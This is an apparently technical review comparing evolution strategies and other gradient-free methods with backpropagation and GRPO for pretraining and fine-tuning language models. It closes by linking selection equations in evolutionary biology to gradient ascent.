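EGGROLL makes large populations practical on one machine, but it doesn't reduce the number of evaluations needed. Its low-rank perturbations leave the error of the gradient estimate almost unchanged, so a network that needed a million candidates per update with full-rank perturbations still needs a million. The combined update isn't restricted to low rank, because it sums a different low-rank matrix from each candidate.

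### A million candidates on sixteen sequences

Sarkar and colleagues used that speed to pretrain a small language model. The model was a recurrent network with six layers of width 256, which read text one character at a time and carried an internal state forward. It had about 4.9 million parameters by their formula, and its weights were all 8-bit integers (int8). Instead of activation functions, the nonlinear steps that networks normally need between layers, it relied on clipping numbers that went out of range. Ordinary backpropagation does not suit such a network, but ES can train it because ES only needs to run it.

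Each update used 16 sequences, and the model read 100 characters of each between updates. Population sizes ranged from 2 to 1,048,576. The comparison model was a Transformer of the same depth and width, trained by backpropagation and plain SGD with 32-bit numbers and the same batch size.

The largest population reached a test loss of 3.40 bits per byte, compared with 3.58 for the Transformer. Bits per byte is the average number of bits needed to encode each byte using the model's predictions, so lower is better. Guessing evenly among all 256 possible byte values would score 8.

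The comparison among population sizes is the clearest finding about data efficiency, because the model, the precision and the amount of text per update were all the same. The model learned more from that text with larger populations, and did much worse with a population of 2 than with the large ones. Extra computation therefore made better use of the same data, which could help where data is scarce and computation is plentiful.

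This trade has a limit. In further runs, Sarkar and colleagues varied the batch from 4 to 1,024 sequences and found that a population needs roughly one sequence for every 4,096 candidates to perform near its best. With only 4 sequences, populations of 262,144 and 1,048,576 did almost equally well. More candidates bring the estimate closer to the gradient of that particular batch, but they cannot make up for the batch being a small sample of the language. By this rule, the largest population should have had 256 sequences instead of 16.

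Evolution compares much less favourably on computation. The largest population took about 180 times as many GPU-hours as the Transformer, and the difference in arithmetic was even larger. Each candidate read one sequence, so an update took 1,048,576 forward passes, whereas backpropagation on 16 sequences takes the equivalent of 48. If the two networks need about the same amount of arithmetic per character, which their sizes suggest, evolution did about 22,000 times as much per update. The ratio in GPU-hours is lower, probably because 16 short sequences leave most of a graphics processor idle during backpropagation and because int8 arithmetic is faster. A backpropagation run with larger batches could have done far more arithmetic in each GPU-hour.

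It is also doubtful that ES caused the lower loss. With small noise, an unlimited population would recover the gradient of the batch, which backpropagation computes exactly. According to the error formula, the actual population's estimate would have had a cosine similarity of at most 0.31 with that gradient, even if every pair had read all 16 sequences. ES may have benefited from smoothing the loss, since its noise was fairly large, but the two runs also differed in architecture, numerical precision and optimizer.

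The optimizer may matter most. Language models are usually trained with AdamW, which sets each parameter's step size from its recent gradients, rather than with plain SGD. The int8 model's update moved each selected parameter by one unit regardless of how steep the slope was, so in that respect it was closer to AdamW than to SGD. A Transformer trained with AdamW, or a similar recurrent network trained by backpropagation, would have been a more informative baseline.

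### The distance to backpropagation

Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré (2026), in *Scaling Zero-Order Pretraining Through Model Sharding*, come closer to that baseline. They trained recurrent models of about 8.4 million parameters to predict educational web text one byte at a time. Their zeroth-order method is essentially ES with small noise and mirrored pairs, except that the noise moves each parameter up or down by a fixed amount instead of a normally distributed one, and in training often leaves it unchanged. They trained the output layer separately, with an exact gradient that needs no backpropagation through the rest of the network.

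They propose a method called SOMA, which splits the model into small networks, or experts. It sorts the training text into $N$ clusters by topic and trains a separate expert on each. At test time, it averages the predictions of up to four experts. The error of a zeroth-order estimate grows with the number of parameters perturbed together, so giving each expert its own loss cuts the relative error by a factor of about $N$. However, the experts cannot learn from one another's text.

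The next table compares runs that used 141 to 152 GPU-hours each, with losses in nats per byte. One nat is about 1.44 bits, so the int8 model's 3.40 bits equals about 2.36 nats, although its loss was measured on different text.

| Method | Candidates per update | Updates | Test loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SOMA, two experts | 128 per expert | 65,000 | 1.76 |
| Single network | 128 | 30,000 | 2.00 |
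| Single network | 512 | 1,320 | 2.11 |
| Single network | 2,048 | 839 | 2.00 |
| EGGROLL, reproduced | 1,048,576 | 7,400 | 2.21 |

Splitting the model into two experts helped more than enlarging the population, partly because the smaller networks completed 2.2 times as many updates per GPU-hour. After 30,000 updates each, the two experts still had a lower loss than the single network (1.87 versus 2.00).

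To isolate the effect of separate losses, Chaubard and colleagues continued training the same set of four experts either with each expert's own loss or with the sum of the losses, using the same data and perturbations. After 1,000 updates, the test loss was 0.035 lower with separate losses, in all three random seeds. Late in training, at a much lower learning rate, the difference after 10,000 updates was only 0.0003.

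EGGROLL did worst in this comparison despite having by far the largest population. The version tested was another group's reproduction, which used 32-bit weights and a different kind of recurrent network, so the ranking is weak evidence of how well a tuned version would do.

All of these differences are small compared with the gap to backpropagation. Chaubard and colleagues also trained models of the same sizes with backpropagation and compared the validation losses.

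| Number of experts | Zeroth-order, 50 GPU-hours | Backpropagation, 50 | Zeroth-order, 100 | Backpropagation, about 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.12 | 1.02 | 2.03 | 1.01 |
| 2 | 1.94 | 1.07 | 1.83 | 1.05 |
| 8 | 2.09 | 1.18 | 2.02 | 1.18 |

A loss of 1.01 means that the model typically gave the correct next byte a probability of about 36%, compared with 16% for the best zeroth-order model in the table. Splitting the model made backpropagation worse at every step. This is expected, because backpropagation has no perturbation noise to reduce, so splitting only removes the shared learning.

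These losses give only a lower limit on the ratio of computation at equal performance, because no zeroth-order run got near a loss of 1.02. Backpropagation through a single network reached that loss after 50 GPU-hours. The longest zeroth-order run, with 256 experts, used 41,900 GPU-hours and passed over each expert's text about 700 times, but its validation loss was still 1.71. The ratio for a loss of 1.02 is therefore above 800, though the hardware and training recipes differed and 256 tiny experts may never reach that loss by any method.

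### Two evaluations per step, and the use of curvature

At the sizes of early GPT models, a zeroth-order method with very few evaluations per step hardly learns. Ma, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating LLM Pretraining with Zeroth-Order Curvature on Idle Serving Compute*, pretrained a Transformer of 355 million parameters on web text, using one mirrored pair per step. Its validation loss stalled near 8.5 nats per token, while AdamW got below 3.0 in the same number of steps. With 770 million parameters and 20,000 steps, the loss was 8.01 for the zeroth-order method and 2.84 for AdamW. A loss of 8.01 is equivalent to choosing among about 3,000 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 2.84 to choosing among about 17.

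The failure is unsurprising given how few slopes the run measured. The 770-million-parameter run measured 20,000 in total, while one update of the largest EGGROLL run measured about 524,000 for a model with less than a hundredth as many parameters. The zeroth-order run also used only about two thirds of AdamW's computation. The result rules out zeroth-order pretraining at this size with this little computation and this few slopes, but it doesn't show what an enormous population would achieve.

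A method that adds the noisy estimates to an exact gradient did worse than AdamW alone, finishing at 3.37 compared with 2.84.

Ma and colleagues propose using the forward passes to estimate curvature instead, meaning how sharply the loss bends along each parameter. Their method, ZO-Curv, takes the direction of each step from backpropagation, estimates curvature from 512 mirrored pairs, and gives parameters with high curvature smaller steps. The curvature estimate can be much less accurate than a gradient and still be useful, because dividing by the wrong positive number changes the length of a parameter's step but not its sign. The method also averages the estimates over many steps and caps the size of each update.

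For a 770-million-parameter model, ZO-Curv matched AdamW's final loss in 10,500 steps instead of 20,000, and in 3.98 hours instead of 7.53. Speedups were similar for models with 125 million to 1.5 billion parameters. These times exclude the 1,024 extra forward evaluations per step, on the assumption that they run on otherwise idle machines. In a test with dedicated hardware for these evaluations, four GPUs trained the model while four others estimated curvature. ZO-Curv took slightly less than half as long as AdamW did on four GPUs, so it used only slightly fewer GPU-hours in total.

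It is less clear why the method works. In Ma and colleagues' formula, the estimate for each parameter equals its true curvature plus a constant, the summed curvature of all parameters divided by the number of pairs. With 770 million parameters and 512 pairs, that constant is about 1.5 million times the average parameter's curvature. Unless a few parameters have nearly all the curvature, every parameter should get almost the same divisor. Yet ZO-Curv matched, step for step, an optimizer that computes the curvature by backpropagation. Replacing the estimate with a single constant would be a useful control. In any case, the method speeds up gradient descent rather than replacing it.

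Curvature can also improve zeroth-order steps themselves. Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré (2026), in *Probe-Space Preconditioning for Fast and Stable Zero-Order Training*, add one unperturbed evaluation to each update. Together with the two scores of a mirrored pair, it gives three points along a line, which is enough to estimate how the loss curves in that direction:

$$\hat c = \frac{(L_+ - L_0) - (L_0 - L_-)}{\epsilon^2}$$

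Here $L_0$ is the unperturbed loss, $L_+$ and $L_-$ are the losses of the mirrored pair, and $\epsilon$ is the perturbation size. The update divides the pair's contribution by $\max(1, |\hat c|^{0.1})$. This correction is mild, since a curvature of 100 million shrinks the contribution only about sixfold, but it prevents a few very sharp directions from destabilising training.

Most of their experiments fine-tune existing language models. The experiment closest to pretraining trains recurrent networks with an external memory, some with about a billion parameters, to memorise one fixed batch. The correction reduced the number of steps by up to a factor of six, and with many perturbations per step the method often took fewer steps than backpropagation. But each of those steps used many evaluations, so the test does not show that the method needs less computation. Memorising one batch is also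 a far narrower task than learning a language.

### Whether the gap grows with model size

In *Scaling Zero-Order Pretraining Through Model Sharding*, Chaubard and colleagues point out that the number of perturbations needed and the computation required to evaluate each one are both roughly proportional to model size. In theory, the computation per zero-order update therefore grows with the square of model size, whereas for backpropagation it grows linearly.

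The largest EGGROLL run had about one candidate for every 4.6 parameters. At the same ratio, a model with 770 million parameters would need 166 million candidates per update, and evaluating each would take about 159 times as much computation. An update would therefore take about 25,000 times as much computation as it did for the small model. A backpropagation update would take 159 times as much, so backpropagation's advantage would grow 159-fold.

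This calculation assumes that the effective dimension grows as fast as the number of parameters, which it did not do on the image tasks. Ma and colleagues confirmed that the cosine between a one-pair estimate and the true gradient falls as the inverse square root of the number of parameters trained, to roughly 0.00004 for their 355-million-parameter model. But a lower cosine need not mean slower learning, as the example with duplicated features showed. In the memorisation test, larger networks needed fewer steps than smaller ones, perhaps because a large network has more ways to fit a single batch.

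The pretraining results are suggestive at best. The two Transformers trained with one pair per step both stalled too early for a comparison to show any effect of scale. Among the SOMA models, an ensemble with 272,000 parameters reached a validation loss of 1.69 in 1,070 GPU-hours, while one with 8.4 million parameters and 256 experts needed 41,900 GPU-hours to reach 1.71. The smaller ensemble used 16 times as many perturbations per update and had fewer, equally small experts, so size is not the only difference. Still, the extra parameters did not lead to a lower loss, whereas in ordinary pretraining they usually do.

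Measuring how the gap between evolution strategies and backpropagation changes with scale would require comparing the computation each needs to reach the same loss at several model sizes. Experiments with large populations have been run only on models below ten million parameters, and those on models with hundreds of millions have used a single pair of perturbations. The gap probably widens with scale, but how quickly is unknown. Multiplying the small-model ratios by the growth in parameters would assume that the gap grows in proportion to model size, which has not been tested.

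## Fine-tuning pretrained language models with evolution strategies

Evolution strategies (ES) work far better for fine-tuning a pretrained model on a narrower task, such as solving maths problems, than for pretraining. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models with billions of parameters using only 30 candidates per update, whereas earlier work had used 10,000 or more for networks with at most a few million parameters.

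According to the error formula, 30 candidates give a gradient estimate with a cosine similarity of about 0.000065 for a model with 7 billion parameters. This is 600 times lower than in the MNIST experiment with 10,000 candidates, and barely higher than the 0.00004 that Ma and colleagues measured for a pretraining method that hardly learned. In practice, ES needs a few hundred updates in total, although it would need over 200 million times as many updates as exact gradient ascent if every parameter direction mattered equally.

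### How a nearly random update can help

In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) used evolution strategies to fine-tune Qwen 2.5 7B, an open-weight language model, on small Sudoku puzzles and on Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. Each run had 500 updates, and every candidate attempted the same 800 problems. The algorithm weighted each candidate's noise by the candidate's z-score (its score minus the population's average, divided by the standard deviation).

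Partway through training, all 30 candidates scored worse than the model they came from, yet the model kept improving.

With a noise scale of 0.001, each candidate lies about 84 units from the current model, almost entirely in directions unrelated to the task. The reward curves downward, so a move that long lowers the score. The drop is similar for every candidate because random vectors in so many dimensions all have nearly the same length, so the remaining differences between scores still carry information about the slope. Averaging the 30 noise vectors gives a step of 7.6 units. If the drop grows with the square of the distance, it is 120 times smaller for the update than for a typical candidate, while the update moves up to half as far along the slope.

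A genetic algorithm with elitism would get stuck at this noise level, because no mutated copy would replace its parent. Dailey and colleagues tested a less extreme form of selection, in which the model took a normal-length step towards only the best of the 30 candidates. The model improved, but less than with averaging. They also tried smaller noise, which did produce candidates better than the parent, but training went worse. Accuracy on a fixed set of problems varies erratically over very short distances, and with small noise these variations obscure the slope.

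The same thing happened when they trained a 60,000-parameter image classifier from random weights with 16 candidates. Progress from candidates that are all worse than the current model is therefore not specific to pretrained models, and it does not by itself explain why 30 candidates are enough.

### What a population of 30 does and doesn't show

The explanation lies in which directions the noise can do damage. In Dailey and colleagues' model of the reward, the expected improvement from one update is approximately

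$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta R] \approx \alpha s - \frac{\alpha^2}{2N}\,\mathrm{tr}(Q)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $N$ is the number of candidates, and $s$ depends on the slope and on how noisy the scores are. The trace $\mathrm{tr}(Q)$ is the downward curvature summed over all parameter directions. The number of parameters does not appear, because flat directions add nothing to the trace.

The formula predicts that the improvement per update rises with population size, then levels off once the second term is small. On Sudoku, the improvement levelled off at about 30 candidates, even though the noise in the update was still 15,000 times as large as the useful part.

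That result holds for one learning rate, however. With more candidates, the second term shrinks and a larger $\alpha$ becomes safe. At the best $\alpha$, the formula gives an improvement of $N s^2 / (2\,\mathrm{tr}(Q))$, proportional to the population. As in the simpler case earlier, population size then barely affects the total number of evaluations, at least until the steps become too long for the approximation. The main question is why so few evaluations are enough. A run with 500 updates of 30 candidates tests 15,000 candidates, or one for every 470,000 parameters.

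The z-scores may explain part of the apparent need for even 30 candidates. In 2023, Malladi and colleagues had already fine-tuned language models with MeZO, a zeroth-order method that uses a single mirrored pair per update and little more memory than running the model. MeZO scored candidates by their loss on labelled examples, which changes smoothly with the parameters, whereas Qiu and colleagues rewarded only correct final answers. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) identified the z-scores as another difference. With two candidates, they are always +1 and −1, whether the raw scores differ by one lucky answer or by half the test. Turning off this normalisation prevented collapse in runs with two candidates and right-or-wrong rewards, on models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

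### Measuring the effective dimension

The usual explanation for the low total is that pretraining leaves few directions that matter for a new task. In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) found that common pretrained models can learn new tasks about as well when training adjusts only a small number of parameters, each of which changes many weights at once.

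In the ES runs, the final weights equal the original weights plus a weighted sum of 15,000 noise vectors, which the algorithm drew without regard to the task. A random subspace with at most 15,000 dimensions, out of 7 billion, therefore contained a much better model for Sudoku.

In *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning*, Liang, Song and colleagues (2026) go further and propose that the number of directions with substantial curvature does not grow in proportion to model size. They tested random perturbations of models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on three reasoning benchmarks, and found that small populations contained improved candidates at every model size. This supports the proposal only indirectly, because they did not measure the curvature and because ES progressed in the Sudoku runs without any improved candidates.

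With fixed settings, the training reward often rises, peaks and then falls, which also fits their hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, ES quickly uses up the gains available in the few steep directions, while noise keeps building up in the many shallow ones until it noticeably lowers the reward.

More direct measurements come from deliberately training very few parameters. *Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) cites work by Morris and colleagues in which a model learned maths reasoning by changing just 13 parameters. The method, TinyLoRA, starts with a few fixed random changes to the network's weight matrices and trains only how much of each to apply.

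Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026), in *How Low Can You Go*, used TinyLoRA and a larger standard adapter to measure how the accuracy gain from reinforcement learning depends on the number of trained parameters. On Qwen2.5-7B, training four parameters raised accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark by 6.9 percentage points, about a quarter of the 28.5-point gain from training 81 million. Training 256 parameters raised it by 16.9 points, more than half of that gain. But on three models from other families (Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek), training up to four parameters raised accuracy by at most 1.9 points.

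The effective dimension therefore depends on the model and on how much of the possible gain one wants. These figures also make random search look somewhat better than it is, because TinyLoRA builds its changes from the strongest directions of the existing weight matrices, while ES perturbs all weights without regard to those directions.

### Accuracy compared with GRPO

The main competitor in these experiments is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the usual reinforcement learning method for teaching language models to reason. For each question, the model writes a group of answers and a program checks each one. GRPO then computes how far each answer's reward $R_i$ is above or below the group's average:

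$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

It then takes a policy gradient step weighted by $A_i$ and limits how much one update can change the probabilities. The group average replaces the value network.

Four research groups have compared the two methods on Countdown, with conflicting results. Sarkar and colleagues quote the scores from Qiu and colleagues' experiment.

| Experiment | Model | ES accuracy | GRPO accuracy |
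| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qiu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 66.8% | 52.8% |
| Sarkar and colleagues | RWKV-7 1.5B | 35% | 23% |
| Hoy and colleagues, 100 ES updates | Qwen3-4B | 75.1% | 74.5% |
| Hoy and colleagues, 300 ES updates | Qwen3-4B | 78.6% | 74.5% |
| Abdi and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Abdi and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B | 15.2% | 37.6% |

Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, used the same ES code as Qiu and colleagues but a different implementation of GRPO. Their GRPO baseline reached 56.4%, while Qiu and colleagues' reached only 52.8% on a model with about five times as many parameters. But the ES scores rise with model size, as one would expect. Differences in evaluation could contribute, but Qiu and colleagues most likely found a large lead for ES because their GRPO baseline was poorly tuned.

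With the stronger baseline, ES was 3 to 4 points behind on all four tasks with the Qwen model. With the Llama model, ES was slightly ahead on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems (55.2% against 53.8%), but 22 points behind on Countdown. Abdi and colleagues used the same ES settings for every run, so tuning may explain that failure too. It is also possible that Countdown depends on more directions in the Llama model than in the Qwen models.

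Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) tuned both methods in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*. After 300 updates, ES was ahead of GRPO on all four of their tasks, by 1.5 to 5.2 points. After 100 updates, it was ahead on three but 6.8 points behind on the fourth, chemistry questions. Which method appears better can therefore also depend on the length of training.

The choice of score can also affect how ES compares with reinforcement learning. Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Best Guess*, measured how often at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. In their GSM8K experiments, the two methods usually scored about the same at $k = 2$, and ES scored higher at larger $k$. They attribute this to reinforcement learning concentrating probability on a few ways of answering, while ES keeps a wider range. They compared models with up to 32 billion parameters, but other groups had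 trained the largest reinforcement learning models.

Taken together, the results suggest that well-tuned versions of both methods usually end within a few points of each other in single-answer accuracy.

### Counting answers as well as hours

Abdi and colleagues gave ES and GRPO the same batch size and number of generated answers per update. On every task except Countdown, ES peaked after a similar number of updates to GRPO, so it used generated answers about as efficiently, though its peak was usually slightly lower. No earlier comparison on networks this large had found ES nearly as data-efficient as a gradient-based method.

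Sarkar and colleagues instead held hardware and time equal. They tuned EGGROLL, their low-rank version of ES, and GRPO separately, then ran each for eight hours on one GPU. EGGROLL reached 35% on Countdown and GRPO reached 23%. But EGGROLL could generate 1,024 answers in parallel and GRPO only 64, because backpropagation uses so much memory. The following totals are not in the paper and assume that each update used one full batch of answers.

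| | EGGROLL | GRPO | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Countdown, answers per update | 1,024 | 64 | 16 |
| Countdown, updates | 618 | 915 | 0.7 |
| Countdown, answers in total | 632,832 | 58,560 | 11 |
| GSM8K, answers per update | 8,192 | 256 | 32 |
| GSM8K, updates | 260 | 340 | 0.8 |
| GSM8K, answers in total | 2,129,920 | 87,040 | 24 |

The Countdown ratio could be higher, at 16, because the paper's list of settings gives 1,536 parallel answers for EGGROLL (256 candidates with six questions each). For GSM8K, the settings match the reported batch sizes.

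EGGROLL also outperformed GRPO on GSM8K, so in both experiments it did better in the same elapsed time but used many more answers. The gap in computation is smaller. According to Kulkarni and colleagues, GRPO does at least four forward passes' worth of work per generated token, because it must reprocess each answer and backpropagate through it. EGGROLL therefore did at most about 3 times as much arithmetic as GRPO on Countdown (4 times with the larger batch) and 6 times as much on GSM8K. These ratios compare what each method used in eight hours and do not show how many answers either would need to reach the same accuracy.

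The choice of RWKV-7 helped EGGROLL here because it is a recurrent network with an internal state of constant size, which leaves more memory for candidates than a transformer would. On a transformer with 4 billion parameters, EGGROLL and reinforcement learning both raised average accuracy over five maths benchmarks from 28.0% to 41.4%. The reinforcement learning scores came from another paper with similar settings.

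EGGROLL also wastes some of its evaluations. Kaya and Hashemi tested LOO-ROLL, an alternative to mirrored pairs that needs one evaluation per direction instead of two. They compared it with EGGROLL for equal training time in 14 settings, on models with up to 14 billion parameters. LOO-ROLL was significantly better in 11 settings, nine of which remained significant after correction for multiple testing, and never significantly worse. With 8 billion parameters, it scored 14.1 points higher than EGGROLL on GSM8K and 8.4 points higher on MATH-500. Gains that large suggest that EGGROLL's estimates, or the number of updates it can complete in the available time, still limit its performance.

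### Large random changes and forgetting

The two methods reach similar accuracy through very different changes to the weights. If nearly all of an ES update is noise, the weights should drift like a random walk. After $T$ updates, Hoy and colleagues calculate, their squared distance from the starting point should be

$$|\Delta\theta|^2 \approx \frac{\alpha^2 d\, T}{N}$$

They trained a model on four tasks in turn, with 100 ES updates for each. Putting their learning rate of 0.00075, 30 candidates and 4 billion parameters into this formula gives the predictions below.

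| ES updates so far | Distance predicted | ES distance measured | GRPO distance measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 86.6 | 87.3 | 1.00 |
| 200 | 122.5 | 122.8 | 1.15 |
| 300 | 150.0 | 150.0 | 1.65 |
| 400 | 173.2 | 173.0 | 1.84 |

The formula predicts the distance to within 1% without any information about the tasks or the rewards. The rewards affect only the direction of the drift, and only slightly. This is enough because useful movement adds up from one update to the next, while the noise partly cancels. If the slope kept pointing the same way, 100 updates would multiply the useful part by 100 but the noise by only 10.

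Hoy and colleagues also blended the weights of the final ES and GRPO models in various proportions, and the blends worked about as well as either model. Most of the distance ES moved the weights therefore had almost no effect on performance on the four tasks.

ES fine-tuning also affected performance outside the training tasks. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the ES model fell from 77.5% to 73.8% over the four tasks, while the GRPO model rose to 78.3%. On a test of following instructions, the ES model gained 2.2 points and the GRPO model lost 1.3. Abdi and colleagues found a clearer loss on HellaSwag, a common-sense test. Their ES model had nearly reached its best Countdown score after about 200 updates, but its HellaSwag accuracy kept declining as training continued and ended roughly 10% below its best. The GRPO model's HellaSwag score stayed stable.

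The low effective dimension explains both the success and the forgetting. Some directions that are flat for Countdown matter for other abilities, and noise along them does damage that the training reward does not measure. By the random-walk formula, stopping early, lowering the learning rate or using more candidates should reduce this damage. Hoy and colleagues confirmed that stopping early helps, since 100 updates per task preserved the earlier tasks much better than 300. Using more candidates requires more evaluations, so a comparison that counts only accuracy on the new task makes small populations look more efficient than they are.

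### Searching only a few parameters

Restricting the search to a few parameters removes most of the noise. Kulkarni and colleagues did this with Bayesian optimization, which is gradient-free but not evolutionary. It chooses each new candidate using a statistical model fitted to all the scores measured so far. The method trained the same TinyLoRA parameters as GRPO, with the same 256 generated answers per step and about as many steps.

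With one, two or four parameters, Bayesian optimization matched or slightly beat GRPO. Averaged over four base models, its lead on MATH-500 was 0.3, 1.3 and 1.0 points, respectively, and it used about 30% of GRPO's computation. With eight parameters, the lead on MATH-500 disappeared for Qwen2.5-7B. With 256, Bayesian optimization was 4.7 points behind, averaged over two Qwen models.

This is a very small-scale example of optimization getting harder as the number of parameters grows. Bayesian optimization did best with few parameters, where the possible gain was smallest. On Qwen2.5-7B, it gained 10.3 points with four parameters, while GRPO gained 16.9 with 256.

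When the model always gave its most likely answer, Bayesian optimization passed GRPO's final accuracy after about 2,000 generated answers, compared with GRPO's 101,000. But Bayesian optimization had trained for that way of answering, whereas GRPO has to train on randomly sampled answers. The fiftyfold ratio also compares the point at which Bayesian optimization passed GRPO's final accuracy with the full length of GRPO's run.

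### Mutations that a language model proposes

All the methods described so far draw their perturbations without using information about why a candidate failed. A language model can instead take a candidate as input and generate a specific change. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025, evolves computer programs this way. A language model generates edits to promising programs, an automatic test scores the results, and the best programs are used to generate further edits.

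GEPA (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to the prompts, or written instructions, given to a language model. A language model reads records of attempts at a task, called rollouts, including any error messages, works out what went wrong, and rewrites the prompt. The algorithm keeps prompts that do best on at least some of the examples, so that different strategies survive. GEPA scored higher on average than GRPO while using up to 35 times fewer rollouts. GRPO used 24,000, so GEPA needed about 700 in the most favourable case.

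The number of parameters no longer determines how many evaluations such a search needs. A written record of a failed attempt can show which step was wrong, and a model that can interpret the record can change only the instruction for that step. Each evaluation then provides far more information than a single score, and the next mutation uses that information.

GEPA's rollout count excludes the pretraining that makes its mutations informative. The model that proposes them learned to read, reason and write code through pretraining by backpropagation, which took vastly more data and computation than the search. GEPA also changes only the prompt, so it can draw out abilities the model already has but cannot change its weights. Its low rollout count is therefore good evidence that evolutionary search can be efficient when a pretrained model proposes the variations, but it is little evidence about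 the efficiency of random mutation.

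## How natural selection's update resembles gradient ascent and where it departs

The standard equations for how selection changes a population have the same form as a step of gradient ascent, even though living populations also mutate at random and no organism computes a gradient. The equations give the direction and length of the step but not the number of births and deaths needed to produce it, so they don't determine how efficient selection is.

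### The Price equation

The most general of these equations comes from Price's *Selection and Covariance* (1970). Let type $i$ in a population have the trait value $z_i$ and the relative fitness $w_i$, meaning its number of offspring divided by the population's average. From one generation to the next, the mean trait changes by

$$\Delta \bar z = \mathrm{Cov}(w, z) + \mathbb{E}(w\,\Delta z)$$

The first term is the effect of selection. It is positive if individuals with higher trait values leave more offspring. The second term covers any average difference between offspring and their parents, such as a bias in mutation.

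Suppose that half of a population is 10 units tall with relative fitness 0.9, and the other half is 12 units tall with relative fitness 1.1. In the next generation, 45% are short and 55% are tall, so the mean height rises by 0.1, from 11 to 11.1. This increase equals the covariance of relative fitness and height.

The covariance between height and relative fitness equals the slope of relative fitness against height (here 0.1 per unit of height) times the variance of height (here 1). *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) uses this relationship to write selection as a force (the slope) multiplied by a metric (the variance, or a covariance matrix if there are several traits). As the variance shrinks, the slope approaches an ordinary gradient. Frank fits Newton's method, SGD and Adam into the same form by changing the metric and adding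 terms for momentum and noise.

The Price equation is an identity, so the fact that so many methods fit it is weaker evidence that they are alike than it seems. Frank calls it a notational description of change. It defines $w_i$ by how many offspring each type actually left, so it holds even if the tall half left more offspring by luck.

### Lande's equation

Russell Lande's result of 1979 makes real assumptions and therefore says more:

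$$\Delta \bar z = G\, \nabla \ln \bar W$$

Here $\bar z$ is the vector of mean traits and $\bar W$ is the population's mean fitness. The gradient measures how log mean fitness changes with a small shift in each mean trait. The matrix $G$ contains the traits' additive genetic variances and covariances. A trait's additive genetic variance is roughly the part of its variation that offspring reliably inherit.

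The derivation uses the same step as the one for ES. If traits are normally distributed with covariance matrix $P$, the gradient of the log density with respect to the mean is $P^{-1}(z - \bar z)$, so

$$\nabla \bar W = \mathbb{E}\left[W(z)\, P^{-1}(z - \bar z)\right] = P^{-1}\,\mathrm{Cov}(W, z)$$

Dividing by $\bar W$ and multiplying by $P$ gives $\mathrm{Cov}(w, z) = P\,\nabla \ln \bar W$. This covariance is the difference between the parents' mean trait values, weighted by number of offspring, and the mean trait values of the whole generation. Offspring inherit only part of this difference, and multiplying it by $GP^{-1}$ gives that part.

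Mean fitness is therefore a smoothed objective like the one ES climbs, with the spread of the population in place of the noise scale $\sigma$. In ES, an engineer sets the noise scale and the learning rate separately. *Direct From Darwin* (Grimmer, 2026) points out that a population's existing variation also acts as its learning rate, so a population with half the genetic variance moves half as far on the same slope.

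Such models usually assume that many genes affect each trait and that trait values are normally distributed, according to the review *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits*. The normality assumption is often reasonable, since most measurable traits are roughly normal on some scale, according to *Phylogenetic divergence of cell biological features*. The gradient form also requires that an organism's fitness not depend on how common its traits are.

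### When the response turns away from the steepest direction

Take two traits that each have a genetic variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.8, perhaps because many of the same genes affect both. Log mean fitness rises by 0.2 per unit of the first trait and falls by 0.1 per unit of the second. Lande's equation gives

$$\Delta \bar z_1 = 1 \times 0.2 + 0.8 \times (-0.1) = 0.12$$

$$\Delta \bar z_2 = 0.8 \times 0.2 + 1 \times (-0.1) = 0.06$$

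The second trait increases even though selection acts against it, because selection on the first trait also increases it. The response is 53 degrees away from the direction in which mean fitness increases fastest. Mean fitness rises by about 1.8%, whereas a step of the same length in that direction would raise it by 3%.

LibreTexts' *The Response of Multiple Traits to Selection* gives a similar example from a population of Darwin's finches. Researchers measured 634 medium ground finches in 1976, and only 15% survived to 1977. Selection favoured heavier birds and deeper bills, with gradients of 0.477 and 0.528. The gradient for bill length was −0.144, so if anything selection favoured shorter bills, yet average bill length rose from 10.63 to 10.95 millimetres in the next generation.

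The genetic correlations among the three traits were between 0.87 and 0.95, so about 94% of the genetic variation (with the traits on a common scale) lay along a single direction, from small birds with small bills to large birds with large bills. The population could therefore change size quickly, but could evolve large bodies with short bills only slowly.

A covariance matrix can also help. Newton's method multiplies the gradient by a matrix to take longer steps in directions where the landscape is flatter. Selection gains the same benefit if the population happens to vary most in those directions. LibreTexts describes simulations in which genetic correlations speed up the climb, and others in which they slow it or lead the population to a different peak.

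### Mutation and acceptance as noisy gradient descent

Lande's equation describes a population that already varies, whereas Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, start with a single neural network. At each step they mutate the network by adding independent normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every parameter. They always accept the mutation if it lowers the loss $U$, and accept it with probability $e^{-\beta \Delta U}$ if it raises the loss by $\Delta U$. The constant $\beta$ sets how strict selection is.

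For very small mutations, the average change per trial is

$$-\frac{\beta \sigma^2}{2}\,\nabla U$$

which is a gradient descent step. If selection is completely strict and rejects every harmful mutation, the average change becomes

$$-\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{\nabla U}{|\nabla U|}$$

This step has the same direction, but its length no longer depends on how steep the slope is. Individual runs follow these averages plus random noise.

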